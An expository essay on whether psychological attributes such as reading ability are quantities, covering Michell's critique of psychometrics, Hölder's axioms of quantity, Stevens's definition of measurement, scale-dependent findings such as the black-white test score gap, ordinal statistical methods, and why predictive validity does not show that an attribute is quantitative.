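# Testing whether an unobservable attribute is a quantity, and why good prediction does not settle it

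## What makes an attribute a quantity

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that builds and interprets tests of mental attributes, such as cognitive abilities, personality traits and social attitudes. An attribute is a property that comes in different levels, such as length, temperature or reading ability. Psychologists cannot observe mental attributes directly. They observe how people respond to test questions, usually summarise the responses as a count of right answers, and propose an ability or trait as a theoretical attribute that explains the responses. People who evaluate AI systems reason similarly when they infer a model's "capability" from benchmark results. There is an old dispute over whether the numbers in such cases measure anything in the way a ruler measures length. Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has argued the sceptical side since 1990.

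Suppose a college gives a 40-question reading test to everyone it admits to its nursing course, and a year later compares the scores with the students' exam marks. The exam mark is the criterion, the outcome the college wants the test to predict. If students with high scores tend to get high marks, the test has predictive validity. Psychologists usually report this as a correlation, which is 0 if score and mark have no straight-line relation and 1 if the marks rise with the scores in a perfect straight line. A correlation of 0.5 would make the test well worth using. The college would naturally explain the result by saying that the test measures reading ability, and that reading ability helps people through the course. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, discusses a similar case. He finds the explanation respectable, but it is one of an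 indefinitely large number, and it includes the claim, which the college has not investigated, that reading ability is a quantity, something that comes in amounts and not merely in higher and lower levels.

### Order

The weaker claim, that reading ability has higher and lower levels, already has some content. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, takes as his model case what mathematicians call a strict simple order. The levels of an attribute form one when the relation "greater than" has three properties:

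- It is transitive: if a is greater than b, and b is greater than c, then a is greater than c.
- It is asymmetric: if a is greater than b, then b is not greater than a.
- It is connected: of any two different levels, one is greater than the other.

Lengths meet all three conditions, and so do military ranks, where a major is above a captain and a captain is above a lieutenant. An attribute whose levels have only this structure is called ordinal.

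Of the three conditions, connectedness fails most easily, as test results show. Suppose Ben answers questions 1 to 25 correctly and Ana only questions 1 to 20. We can tell without counting that Ben did better, because he got everything right that Ana did, and more. Now suppose Chloe answers questions 11 to 36 correctly. She has 26 right answers to Ben's 25, but each of them got questions right that the other got wrong, so by the same standard neither did better. This relation is transitive and asymmetric but not connected, so it is a partial order, in which some pairs of levels have no ranking. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, considers such response patterns more fundamental than scores, because you can work out the score from the pattern but not the reverse, and because whatever goes on in the test-taker's mind produces the pattern first. The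 ability behind the answers could still be fully ordered. Michell claims only that a theory of partially ordered ability starts out no less plausible than a theory of ability as a quantity.

### What a quantity has besides order

A quantity has additive structure as well as order. The standard account of how it differs from an attribute that is only ordered comes from the mathematician Otto Hölder, who published axioms for continuous quantity in 1901. In Michell's restatement, the plus sign stands for a relation among levels of the attribute, not for the addition of numbers. a + b = c means that c consists entirely of two separate parts, a and b, as a length of five feet consists of a length of two feet and a length of three. In the 2008 version, the conditions for additive structure are:

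1. Any two levels are either the same or differ by a third level of the same attribute. If one plank is longer than another, the excess is itself a length. (Exactly one of these holds: a = b; or a = b + c for some c; or b = a + c for some c.)
2. A whole is greater than its part: a + b > a. Extend a plank by any length and it becomes longer.
3. The order of the parts makes no difference: a + b = b + a. Two rods end to end reach equally far whichever comes first.
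4. The grouping of the parts makes no difference: a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c. With three rods, joining the first two and then adding the third gives the same length as adding the first to the other two.
5. Any two levels have a sum. There is no longest length.
6. Below any level there is a smaller one. There is no shortest length.
7. Every collection of levels that has an upper bound has a least upper bound. Take all the lengths that fall short of the diagonal of a square: the diagonal itself is the smallest length that none of them exceeds. In plain terms, the series of lengths has no gaps.

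Any attribute that meets these conditions also meets the three conditions for a strict simple order, but an attribute can be ordered without meeting them all. For example, a major outranks a captain, but no rank combines with the rank of captain to make up the rank of major, so military rank fails the first condition. The seventh condition concerns only order, so evidence that an attribute varies continuously, without sharp categories, is not evidence that it is a quantity. Michell warns about this because psychologists often treat "continuous" and "quantitative" as synonyms.

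For length, people can check some of the conditions physically. If a rod is exactly as long as two shorter rods laid end to end, it must still match them after the two are swapped. If it didn't, the third condition would be false. Other conditions, including the seventh, never get a direct test of their own. The claim that a given attribute has this structure is still empirical, so it may turn out to be false. We can call this claim the quantity hypothesis.

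Lengths add when rods are laid end to end, but some quantities don't add when objects are combined. Pouring a litre of water into another litre leaves the density unchanged, and combining two cups of tea at 40°C gives tea at 40°C. Density and temperature are still quantities, and Michell's reading of the plus sign explains how they can be. On that reading, the additive relation holds between levels of the attribute, whether or not some way of combining objects displays it. Combining objects does display it for length, at least for lengths that people can handle. The evidence for density comes through other quantities, because mass divided by volume is the same for every sample of a pure substance under the same conditions and differs from one substance to the next. Temperature came to be accepted as a quantity through links between thermometer readings and quantities that physicists had already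 established.

We cannot combine two people's abilities as we can lay two rods end to end, but that does not count against the hypothesis that ability is a quantity. We cannot combine densities or temperatures this way either, and there is indirect evidence that both are quantities. Psychologists would need similar evidence for ability.

### Ratios, and the traditional idea of measurement

Addition makes ratios possible. Adding a level to itself gives multiples, and multiples allow comparisons that order alone cannot settle. Suppose four planks are 9, 5, 4 and 3 feet long. The ratio of the first to the third is 2.25, which is greater than the ratio of the second to the fourth, about 1.67. Shortening the first plank to 6 feet leaves the order of the planks unchanged, but the ratio of the first to the third falls to 1.5 and is now the smaller of the two. Somebody who knew only which planks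 were longer than which could not tell the two cases apart.

Euclid compared ratios of lengths without assigning numbers to the lengths themselves, and Hölder built his axioms to fit Euclid's rule. The ratio of a to b is greater than the ratio of c to d when there are whole numbers n and m such that n copies of a, laid end to end, are longer than m copies of b, while n copies of c are not longer than m copies of d. In the first set of planks, one 9-foot plank is longer than two 4-foot planks, and one 5-foot plank is not longer than two 3-foot planks, so n = 1 and m = 2 show that the ratio of 9 to 4 is greater than the ratio of 5 to 3.

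Michell compares ratios to identify what a quantity has beyond order. In his comparison of a:b with c:d, a is at least as great as c. If b is no greater than d, order alone guarantees that the first ratio is at least as great as the second. If b is greater than d, order does not determine which ratio is greater, and the answer depends on additive structure. He shows that the two classes of comparison are equally numerous and concludes that order is half of quantity and addition the other half. Both classes are infinite, so "half" is better read as a figure of speech than as a count. The division is still useful because only comparisons of the second kind provide any information about whether an attribute is more than ordinal.

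Hölder proved that if some level b of a continuous quantity is chosen as the unit, then for any level a there is a positive real number r, the ratio of a to b, such that a = r × b. Comparing multiples of a and b gives bounds on r. If three copies of a table laid end to end are longer than seven copies of a rod, the table is more than 7/3 rods long, and further comparisons can narrow the range to any desired precision. A cricket pitch is 22 yards long because 22 is the ratio of its length to the length of a yard. In the traditional definition, which Michell traces through the physical sciences, measurement is the discovery or estimation of the ratio between some level of a quantity and a unit of the same quantity. Only quantities are measurable on this definition, because an attribute without additive structure has no such ratios to estimate.

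### Stevens's definition

Most psychologists learn a different definition of measurement. In 1946 the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens defined it as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rule", and by 1959 he was adding that any rule would do. Cosma Shalizi, in a review of Michell's later book *Measurement in Psychology*, remarks that under this definition social security numbers are measurements of people.

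Stevens thought some of these assignments were more informative than others, and he sorted them into four types of scale. On a nominal scale, the numbers only mark things as the same or different, like the numbers on football shirts. On an ordinal scale, they also rank things. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also stand for equal differences in the attribute, but the zero point is arbitrary. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has a true zero as well, so 20 feet is twice as long as 10 feet.

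Stevens's scheme should seemingly have led psychologists to examine their attributes. An interval scale presupposes additive structure, because the differences between levels must add up even if the levels themselves do not. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 textbook became a standard work on test theory, wrote that test theorists specify the interval scale most often. This committed Lord, Novick and their readers to the quantity hypothesis. According to Michell, psychometricians avoided the consequence by reading Stevens's scheme backwards. They inferred that test scores must lie on an interval scale from what people routinely do with them, such as multiplying by a constant and adding another, rather than inferring the type of scale from the structure of the attribute.

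Michell considers and rejects the reply, which a psychometrician might make, that a discipline can define its own words. His argument here does not seem to me to depend on any dispute over vocabulary.

Psychometric theories posit quantitative relations between abilities and test scores. In factor analysis, for instance, a score is a weighted sum of a person's levels on several underlying abilities, and only quantities can be summed. Psychologists who hold such theories are therefore committed to the view that abilities have additive structure, however they define measurement.

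Michell therefore divides quantification into two tasks. The scientific task is to find out whether the attribute is quantitative, which means devising situations where the result should differ depending on whether it is. The instrumental task is to build a procedure that estimates the attribute's levels. The scientific task comes first logically, because until someone has done it, there may be nothing for the procedure to estimate. The college with its reading test has started the instrumental task but not the scientific one.

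### How psychology came to skip the first task

Michell's history begins with Gustav Fechner, whose 1860 book founded psychophysics, the experimental study of sensation. Descartes had placed colours, tastes and other sensory qualities in the mind, which he thought mathematics could not describe. Fechner believed that mind and body were two aspects of one reality, and that all of it was quantitative. To measure a sensation, he strengthened a stimulus until a person could just notice the change, then repeated the process and counted each step as one unit.

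Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that sensations do not stand in additive relations, so calling one ten times as intense as another has no meaning. Fechner dismissed such objections as "mere writing in the sand". He took it as self-evident that a total made up of n equal steps is n times one step. But as Michell points out, that holds only if the steps add, which was the point in dispute. Whether they add could also be tested. Suppose a listener judges the loudness gap between tones A and B equal to the gap between D and E, and the gap between B and C equal to the gap between E and F. The gaps add only if the listener also judges the gap from A to C equal to the gap from D to F, which a real listener might not do.

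Mental testers shared Fechner's confidence that mental attributes are quantities. Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that a general ability contributes to performance on all intellectual tasks, tested how many abilities were needed to explain his data, but not whether any of them was a quantity. Edward Thorndike wrote in 1918: "Whatever exists at all exists in some amount." His former student Truman Kelley wrote in 1929 that the measuring device comes first and what it measures comes second. By then tests had a large market. Three million American children a year were taking them by 1922, and of the 338 papers in the first ten years of the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, 150 reported mental measurements of some kind. The word "measurement" helped to sell the tests, but Michell notes that their usefulness never depended on their measuring anything, since a statistical link between scores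 and outcomes is enough for prediction.

The objection resurfaced in 1932, when the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether anyone could measure the intensity of sensations. Reese (1943), in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, records that its members came from the Association's physics and psychology sections. They included Norman Campbell, the leading theorist of physical measurement. The committee, usually named after its chairman, Allan Ferguson, reported in 1938 and 1940. Its test case was Stevens's loudness scale. In the final report, the members who were not psychologists agreed that psychophysical methods did not amount to measurement, because nobody had shown that sensations add.

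Stevens published his definition six years later and presented it as Campbell's. He wanted a scale of loudness with meaningful ratios, which the definition alone did not provide, so he relied on operationism, the doctrine that a scientific concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to identify it. If "half as loud" means only that a listener calls a tone half as loud, then the listener's judgment is enough to create a ratio scale, and there is no further fact to check. The same approach worked for mental tests. If an ability is defined as whatever a test score represents, it is quantitative by definition, because scores are counts.

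Michell interprets the definition as a rationalization Stevens devised to save his loudness scale. The dates and the choice of target are consistent with this interpretation, but it is an inference about Stevens's motive, and the case against the definition does not depend on it.

### The charge of pathological science

In 1990 Michell called psychological measurement perhaps no more than a pretence. He dropped that word because it suggested an intention to deceive, used "methodological thought disorder" in 1997, and settled on "pathological science" in 2000. His charge is that the mainstream of a discipline accepts a hypothesis without any serious attempt to test it, and that the discipline then ignores this failure or, in extreme cases, disguises it. Michell does not consider the first part pathological on its own, because scientists may not realize that a question is empirical or may not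 yet know how to test it. A psychometrician who openly said that the hypothesis was only assumed for now and still had to be tested would escape the charge. Michell (2004) aims it at all mainstream psychometricians, including those who use item response models, which are statistical models that give a person's chance of answering a question correctly. He exempts R. Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and their associates, who worked out the theory of how to test for additive structure.

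Michell's evidence for the first part of the charge is that journals, course syllabuses and textbooks in psychometrics contain almost nothing on how to test the quantity hypothesis. He acknowledges a small, continuous line of experiments on the question, but most of them concern sensations such as loudness rather than abilities or traits.

The second part rests largely on a survey. In June 1995 Michell went through the psychology library of the Catholic University of Leuven and found 44 books, published between the early 1950s and the early 1990s, that define measurement. Thirty-nine used Stevens's form, which defines measurement as the assignment of something to something according to something. None of the 44 came close to the traditional definition. Michell used only one library and the books that were easy to find there, so the exact proportion means little, but the choice of books is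 unlikely to explain why the traditional definition was missing from all of them. The survey shows how psychologists taught the concept, but it is weaker evidence about why they left the hypothesis untested.

In 1964 Luce and John Tukey published the theory of conjoint measurement, which derives additive structure from the order of the joint effects of two factors. Psychometricians could no longer say that nobody knew how to run a test, but most in the mainstream took little notice of the theory. In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff gave a milder explanation for this than Michell's, attributing it mainly to the difficult mathematics, a shortage of striking empirical results and the theory's trouble handling error in the data. If Cliff is right, the first part of Michell's charge still holds but the second is somewhat weaker, because avoiding a difficult tool is not the same as hiding the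 need for it. Michell replies that people who accept Stevens's definition would see no need for the tool however easy it was.

The *British Journal of Psychology* printed five commentaries with the 1997 article. In *Reply to Kline, Laming, Lovie, Luce and Morgan*, Michell (1997) separates the points that amplify his argument from those that criticize it. He defends three theses against the critics: that psychologists are committed to the scientific task, that they have, with few exceptions, ignored it, and that the discipline has a defence mechanism against recognizing that the task exists.

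Unlike the other critics, Lovie attacked the view of science behind the charge, calling it a "hard-nosed (and very outdated) positivist and empiricist/realist line". He wrote in the tradition of Thomas Kuhn, the historian who held that scientists normally work within a framework of shared assumptions, a paradigm, without criticizing it. If healthy sciences work this way, an unexamined assumption at the base of psychometrics is not pathological. Michell replied at length in 2000. He accepts that researchers assume a great deal while working on particular problems. Borrowing an analogy from the philosopher Susan Haack, he compares them to someone using the long entries in a crossword to fill in the short ones. But a sensible solver erases a long entry that conflicts with the clues. Psychometricians, he says, have written "quantitative" into the first space with twelve squares and pasted a clue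 of their own over the original. Lovie's point does count against the word "pathological", which depends on a contestable picture of how science normally works, but the hypothesis that psychological attributes are quantitative remains untested.

Michell wrote in 2008 that psychometricians had met the critique largely with silence. That has changed a little. Uher (2020), in *Psychometrics is Not Measurement*, still lists the untested assumption of quantity among the field's standing problems. But *Measurement Theory*, a chapter of an online psychometrics text, introduces students to the disagreement and cites both sides, whereas the 44 books Michell examined gave readers little reason to ask whether the assumption was true.

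In *A Critique of a Measurement-Theoretic Critique*, Laming (1997) called Michell's article a very scholarly and well-argued polemic, but thought it should have explained why its argument matters to a working psychologist. Laming's own explanation was that the rule for assigning numbers determines which arithmetic on them is meaningful, even for ordinary operations such as averaging.

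## Deciding whether a conclusion needs a quantity or only an order

Many uses of test scores don't depend on whether the attribute is a quantity, so the first practical step is to find out whether the conclusion at hand does. A simple check is to replace the scores with other numbers in the same order, such as their squares or square roots. If the attribute is only ordinal, the new numbers represent it as well as the old ones did. A conclusion needs only order if it holds under every such rescaling, and more than order if even one overturns it.

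Suppose group A rises from 10 to 20 on a test over a year, and group B rises from 30 to 38. A gained more, 10 points against 8. Squaring the scores reverses this result, because A then rises from 100 to 400, a gain of 300, and B from 900 to 1,444, a gain of 544. Comparisons of averages can also reverse. Scores of 2 and 9 have a higher average than two scores of 5 (5.5 against 5), but their square roots have a lower average (2.21 against 2.24). An interval scale would not allow squares or roots, because they make equal differences unequal, so both original results would hold.

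A college that ranks its applicants by score and admits the top tenth will admit the same people on any of these scales. It needs more than order to say that weak readers improved more than strong ones, or that reading ability grew faster in the first term than in the second. But the check assumes that the ranking is valid. If reading ability is only partially ordered, as Michell thinks possible, even ranking by total score goes beyond what the answers support.

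### Comparisons that hold on every scale

Some comparisons of averages and gains need only an order. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, cite a condition that Spencer published in 1983. One group has a higher average than another on every order-preserving scale if the share of its members who reach each score is at least as large as the other group's, and larger for some scores.

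This is easy to check on real data. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on ordinal methods, print the answers of 829 Americans who were asked in 2006 whether the government should fund stem-cell research. The four options ran from "definitely not fund" to "definitely fund". From their counts we can work out how many people in each religious group chose a given answer or a more favourable one:

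| Answer, or a more favourable one | Fundamentalist | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably not fund | 85% | 91% | 92% |
| Probably fund | 65% | 76% | 81% |
| Definitely fund | 21% | 26% | 42% |

The percentages rise from left to right in every row, so in this sample religious liberals favoured funding more than moderates did, and moderates more than fundamentalists, however we space the four answers. But the spacing does affect which difference is larger. If we score the answers 1 to 4, liberals are 0.23 above moderates and moderates are 0.22 above fundamentalists. If we score "definitely fund" as 3.5 instead of 4, the differences become 0.15 and 0.19, so the second is now larger.

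Comparing two gains requires only an order when the range of one contains the range of the other. A group that goes from 10 to 40 has gained more than a group that goes from 20 to 30, on any scale that preserves the order of the scores, because it started lower and finished higher.

### Interactions

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. "Group A gained more than group B" describes an interaction, since the effect of a year's teaching depends on the group. Psychologists often build theories on interactions, but *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) showed how easily a change of scale can remove an interaction.

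Loftus's example is an imaginary memory experiment. People study some material under one of two conditions and try to recall it after 5 or 20 seconds. Recall is better in the first condition at both delays. It falls with time in both conditions, but further in the second. A typical research report would conclude that people forget faster in the second condition. Loftus points out that a theory of memory is about the quality of the stored information, which nobody observes, and that researchers usually assume only that better information produces more correct answers. He draws four rising curves that could connect quality to the chance of a correct answer. The second condition loses more quality on two of the curves, the losses are equal on the third, and the first condition loses more on the fourth.

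Suppose recall falls from 95% to 85% in the first condition and from 60% to 45% in the second. In percentage points, the loss is larger in the second condition, 15 against 10. Item response models commonly use a different scale, the logarithm of the odds of success. On that scale, the loss is 1.21 in the first condition and 0.61 in the second, so forgetting is faster in the first. Neither scale is obviously the right one for measuring the quality of a memory.

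An interaction holds on every scale if the lines cross, for example if the first condition is better after 5 seconds and the second is better after 20. A finding of no interaction depends on the scale if both factors have an effect, because losses that are equal in percentage points will be unequal on other scales. Researchers can say more if they know something about how the chance of success depends on memory quality. If they know that each improvement in quality adds less to that chance than the one before, the only ambiguous results are those in which the conditions draw closer together as recall improves.

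The overall effect of a factor is not always safe to interpret, although Loftus treats it that way. It is safe in his example, where one condition is better at both delays. But if one condition scores 2 and 9 at the two delays and the other scores 5 and 5, taking square roots reverses the overall difference. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue that with two factors at two levels each, the smallest of the three effects (the two overall effects and the interaction) is always uninterpretable. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give examples from research on forgetting and ageing in which ignoring this problem leads to wrong conclusions.

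### The gap between black and white children's reading scores

The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported in 2004 and 2006 that the gap in test scores between black and white American children is modest when they enter kindergarten and widens sharply in the early school years. This claim about growth may depend on the scale. Bond and Lang explain why the spacing of a test's levels is open to question. A test might cover three skills: reading and writing English, reading and writing Latin, and conversing fluently in Latin. Counting the skills mastered treats all three steps as equal, but few people would value them equally.

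Bond and Lang searched for the order-preserving scales on which the gap grew least and most. They used reading scores from the Peabody Individual Achievement Test, with roughly 2,800 children in each grade, and from the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K), with 11,414 children. They defined the gap as the difference between the average white and black scores, divided by the standard deviation of scores in that grade.

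| Test | Scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peabody | Published | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Peabody | Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Peabody | Most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| ECLS-K | Published | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K | Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ECLS-K | Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |

An obvious objection is that the computer search for extreme scales found strange ones. On the Peabody test, they are close to staircases, with almost no difference between scores on the same step. Bond and Lang reply that this is not absurd for young children, who may differ mainly in whether they have a few skills such as recognising letters. I think the better reply is a less extreme scale they also tried, which they chose to make early scores predict later ones as well as possible. On the Peabody test, it raised the correlation with an earlier vocabulary test only from 0.32 to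 0.35. Yet the gap shrinks slightly on this scale, from 0.24 to 0.19, whereas it more than doubles on the published scale. The third-grade figure is less reliable than the others because about 18% of third-graders scored above the highest kindergarten score. On the ECLS-K test, the gap still grows with the same method, but by 0.26 instead of 0.35, and all of the growth comes after first grade.

Some findings held on every ECLS-K scale tried. Black children were at least half a standard deviation behind by third grade, and the gap at kindergarten entry disappeared once the analysis took account of a few family characteristics, such as socioeconomic status and the number of children's books at home. When one specialist in educational measurement discussed the paper with colleagues, their reactions ranged from "that is deeply disturbing" to "that cannot be important". The Peabody results justify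 the first reaction when it comes to the claim that the gap widens.

Bond and Lang (2018), in *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, later replaced each score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the gap developed on this scale. Differences on the scale have a clear meaning because years of education are a quantity, but equal differences in expected schooling need not be equal differences in reading ability.

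### Ratings treated as numbers

Questionnaire answers and star ratings raise the same problem, because the step from one star to two may not equal the step from four to five. According to the teaching notes *Ordinal Models*, a 2018 study by the psychologists Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke examined 68 psychology articles that analysed ordinal data and found that all of them used metric models, which treat the ratings as numbers with equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke say, in Bürkner and Vuorre's summary, that such models can miss real differences, report false ones, distort the size of differences and even reverse their direction. Averaging several questions does not remove the problem.

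Two analyses of the same star ratings can put different films ahead, each by a clear margin. Kruschke gives an example in a blog post, *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018). He compares the ratings of two films with a t-test, the usual test for a difference between two averages, and with an ordered-probit model. This model assumes that people's liking for a film varies continuously and follows a normal distribution, and that thresholds divide the range of liking into one star, two stars and so on. The analyst estimates the thresholds from the data without assuming that they are equally spaced. In Kruschke's example, the two methods favour different films, and the ordered-probit model fits the ratings much better.

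This example is weaker evidence against the t-test than it looks. A reader, Laszlo Treszkai, commented that the second film's ratings are essentially the first film's with some moved from one star to four, but the model gives the second film the lower average. If his description is right, the second film has the higher average rating however we space the stars, so the t-test's result passes the rescaling check. The model's opposite result then depends on the assumption that liking is normally distributed. Kruschke replied that average liking isn't the only guide to a film's quality, and that the results are hard to interpret because the raters selected themselves.

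Other researchers think that treating ordinal scores as numbers is usually harmless. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) takes this position for factor analysis of questionnaires. Jones (2021) notes that linear regression often loses little when a rating scale has five or more levels, but also cites recent demonstrations of serious errors. The damage to correlations is often small. The numbers 1 to 5, for example, correlate at 0.98 with their squares, so replacing one set with the other will rarely make much difference to a correlation with something else. In a 1966 passage that Bond and Lang quote, Robert Thorndike, the son of Edward Thorndike, argued that unequal steps do little harm in "rough and ready" studies of relationship but matter a good deal more for "something as fragile as a change score". His distinction is about right, and it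 fits the Peabody results, where a rescaling that hardly changed the correlation reversed the trend in the gap.

So the practice is fairly safe for a claim about how strongly two things are related if the plausible rescalings are close to straight lines over the range where most scores fall, and for a claim that one group is ahead of another if the groups meet Spencer's condition. It is riskier when one group's scores are much more spread out than the other's, or when many people have the highest or lowest possible score. A claim only about the scores, such as that one class answered three more questions correctly on average, needs no assumption about the attribute, because numbers of correct answers are already quantities.

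Researchers who use an ordinal variable as a predictor can check part of this by fitting one model that forces equal steps between categories and another that lets each category have its own effect, then testing whether the second fits better (*Ordinal Independent Variables*, 2020). If it doesn't, equal steps are good enough for predicting that outcome, though the steps in the attribute may still be unequal. Bürkner and Vuorre add Liddell and Kruschke's practical argument that researchers often have to fit an ordinal model to find out whether the metric one was acceptable, and by then they might as well report the ordinal one.

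### Methods that need only order

The simplest alternatives use ranks. The Mann–Whitney test compares two groups by counting, across all pairs of one person from each group, how often the person from the first group scores higher. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Rescaling the scores changes neither result as long as it preserves their order.

Ranks can't support a claim about growth. In an example from Bond and Lang, a test has four levels, numbered 0 to 3. Two black children start at levels 0 and 2, and two white children at levels 1 and 2. A year later, every child has moved up one level, so any comparison of ranks gives the same result in both years. But if levels 1 and 2 are almost the same, the gap has fallen from 1.15 standard deviations to about zero. If instead 0 is close to 1 and 2 is close to 3, the gap has risen from about zero to 1.15. Averaging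 percentile ranks still involves a choice of scale, because it treats every step in the ranking as the same size.

Ordinal regression is regression for outcomes that are ordered categories. One kind is the ordered-probit model, and another is the sequential model, which suits outcomes that people reach one step at a time. Bürkner and Vuorre use the sequential model for the number of years a marriage lasts before divorce, because a couple can divorce in the seventh year only if they did not divorce in the first six. Renumbering the categories makes no difference to these models. However, the models treat the categories as arising from a continuous variable, and they add up the effects of the predictors on that variable. A researcher who takes the variable to be a real attribute has assumed that the attribute is a quantity.

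Robert Mokken, a Dutch political scientist, proposed a method in 1971 that assumes less. It requires that a single attribute lies behind the answers, that answers to different questions are otherwise unrelated, and that the chance of a correct answer never falls as the attribute rises, without assuming any particular shape for the rise. If these assumptions hold for questions marked right or wrong, people with higher total scores tend to be higher on the attribute. A stricter version also requires the questions to have the same order of difficulty for everyone. To check the fit, the researcher counts how often someone fails an easier question but passes a harder one, and compares this with the count expected if the answers were unrelated. Chloe, who missed the first ten questions in the earlier example but got later ones right, would add many such cases if the early questions were easier.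 The test would fail the check if many people answered this way.

The psychologist Paul Barrett has tried to turn Michell's critique into advice for practitioners. *Beyond psychometrics* (Barrett, 2003) describes three options: look for variables that experiments can show to be quantitative, work with non-quantitative structures, or practise what he calls applied numerics, which aims only at usefulness. *The EFPA Test-Review Model* (Barrett, 2017) criticises the test-review guidelines of the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations for relying on statistics such as Pearson correlations and factor analysis. Barrett would have test developers sort people into broad ordered classes and check reliability by retesting the same people. He works for Cognadev, which sells the newer kind of assessment that he says the guidelines don't fit, so he has a commercial interest in changing them.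 His advice on retesting doesn't depend on that interest, and anyone can follow it with an ordinary test.

### The IQ cutoff of 70

In *Does it Matter if Psychological Attributes Do Not Vary as Quantities?*, Barrett thinks the issue has serious consequences in US death penalty cases. He says that whether a person convicted of homicide can face the death penalty depends on whether their IQ is below or above 70. He wants lawyers to ask the expert witness what observable difference in intelligence separates a score of 65 from one of 75. The cutoff is less strict than he suggests, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) that a state could not treat a score slightly above 70 as conclusive, because IQ tests have a margin of error.

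The cutoff itself passes the rescaling check, because if we square every IQ score and move the cutoff from 70 to 4,900, the same people fall below it. The margin of error is harder to defend on order alone. A psychologist who reports a score of 72, give or take 5 points, normally gets the 5 by treating points as equal units, and Barrett is right that nobody has shown they are equal units of intelligence. But the psychologist can give a court the information it needs just by counting how many people who score 72 on a first test score 70 or below on a second.

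Order also doesn't explain why the line should be at 70. Barrett recommends actuarial evidence, meaning records of how often people with given scores go on to have particular outcomes. For a legal cutoff, the relevant records would cover what people on either side of the line can understand and do. They could justify treating someone who scores 65 differently from someone who scores 75, even if nobody can say whether those two differ as much in intelligence as two people who score 80 and 90.

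## What successful prediction shows about an attribute

Records of how earlier test-takers fared are generally enough for prediction. If 80 of the last 100 students with high reading scores passed the nursing course, and 45 of the last 100 with low scores, the college can advise new applicants without any theory of reading ability. A car insurer relies on similar records to charge young drivers more without measuring recklessness. Tests can be useful without measuring anything, a point Michell traced in his 2000 article to Andrew Comrey's article *Mental Testing and the Logic of Measurement* (1951) and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's book *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957).

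Other testers have drawn more from prediction. Kelley argued in 1929 that mental tests must measure something worthwhile because they add to our knowledge of "what people can be counted on to do in the future". Michell's answer to this way of thinking comes down to three steps:

1. A score predicts a criterion if it has a statistical relation to it. Prediction requires nothing else.
2. An attribute that is only ordered, or only partly ordered, can produce such a relation.
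3. So successful prediction does not favour the hypothesis that the attribute is a quantity over the hypothesis that it is merely ordered, or partly ordered.

The first step follows from the definition of predictive validity, and a single example is enough to establish the second. The third does not quite follow from these two, because successful prediction would still be some evidence of a quantity if quantities usually predicted well and ordinal attributes rarely did. To reach the third step, Michell needs the stronger claim that both kinds of attribute would predict about equally well.

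### Three skills and one score

Suppose students succeed on a hospital placement if they have at least two of three skills: reading charts, calculating doses and talking to patients. Half the students have each skill, and having one skill makes a student no more likely to have another. The college scores students by counting their skills, from 0 to 3.

Students who succeed have 2.25 skills on average, and students who fail have 0.75. To get the correlation, we multiply the difference, 1.5, by the standard deviation of success (0.5, when half succeed) and divide by the standard deviation of the score (0.87), which gives 0.87. The correlation would be 1 if success rose in equal steps with the score, but here success jumps from none of the students with one skill to all of those with two.

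Yet the score does not rank students by what they can do. Someone who can only read charts and someone who can only calculate doses both score 1, but neither can do what the other can. Someone who can calculate doses and talk to patients scores 2, but can't read charts as the first student can. The three skills allow eight combinations, which make 28 pairs. In 19 of these pairs, one combination contains every skill in the other, but in the remaining nine, each contains a skill that the other lacks. The combinations therefore form only a partial order, like the response patterns of Ben and Chloe.

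The score is a number of skills, which is itself a quantity, since two skills and one more make three. But the score does not measure one underlying quantity, because it adds up three different skills. A student who learns to calculate doses goes up by one point, and so does a student who learns to talk to patients, but nothing in the example makes these equal gains in a single ability.

How well the count predicts also depends on the criterion. For a job that requires only calculating doses, the correlation between the count and success falls to 0.58, although a test of that one skill would predict success perfectly.

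The example can be made more realistic by letting the skills correlate with one another, as answers to real test questions usually do. Suppose half the students went to good schools, where they had an 80% chance of learning each skill, and half went to poor ones, where the chance was 20%. Half the students still have each skill, but any two skills now correlate at 0.36, and the correlation between the count and success rises to 0.90. Students with different single skills are as hard to rank as before. The skills correlate because of a difference between two kinds of school, which need not be a quantity either.

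### Four ranks and two codings

The second example uses a fully ordered attribute, military rank. There are four ranks, with the same number of officers in each. From the lowest rank to the highest, pay (in thousands) rises from 10 to 20, 40 and 50, while the number of soldiers under an officer's command rises from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. An analyst can code the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 8, and both codings preserve the order.

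| Criterion | Values at the four ranks | Correlation, ranks coded 1, 2, 3, 4 | Correlation, ranks coded 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10, 20, 40, 50 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Soldiers commanded | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The first coding predicts pay better, and the second predicts command size better. If the better predictor had the truer spacing, the top two ranks would be one unit apart when we predicted pay and four units apart when we predicted command size. The ranks are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what is being predicted.

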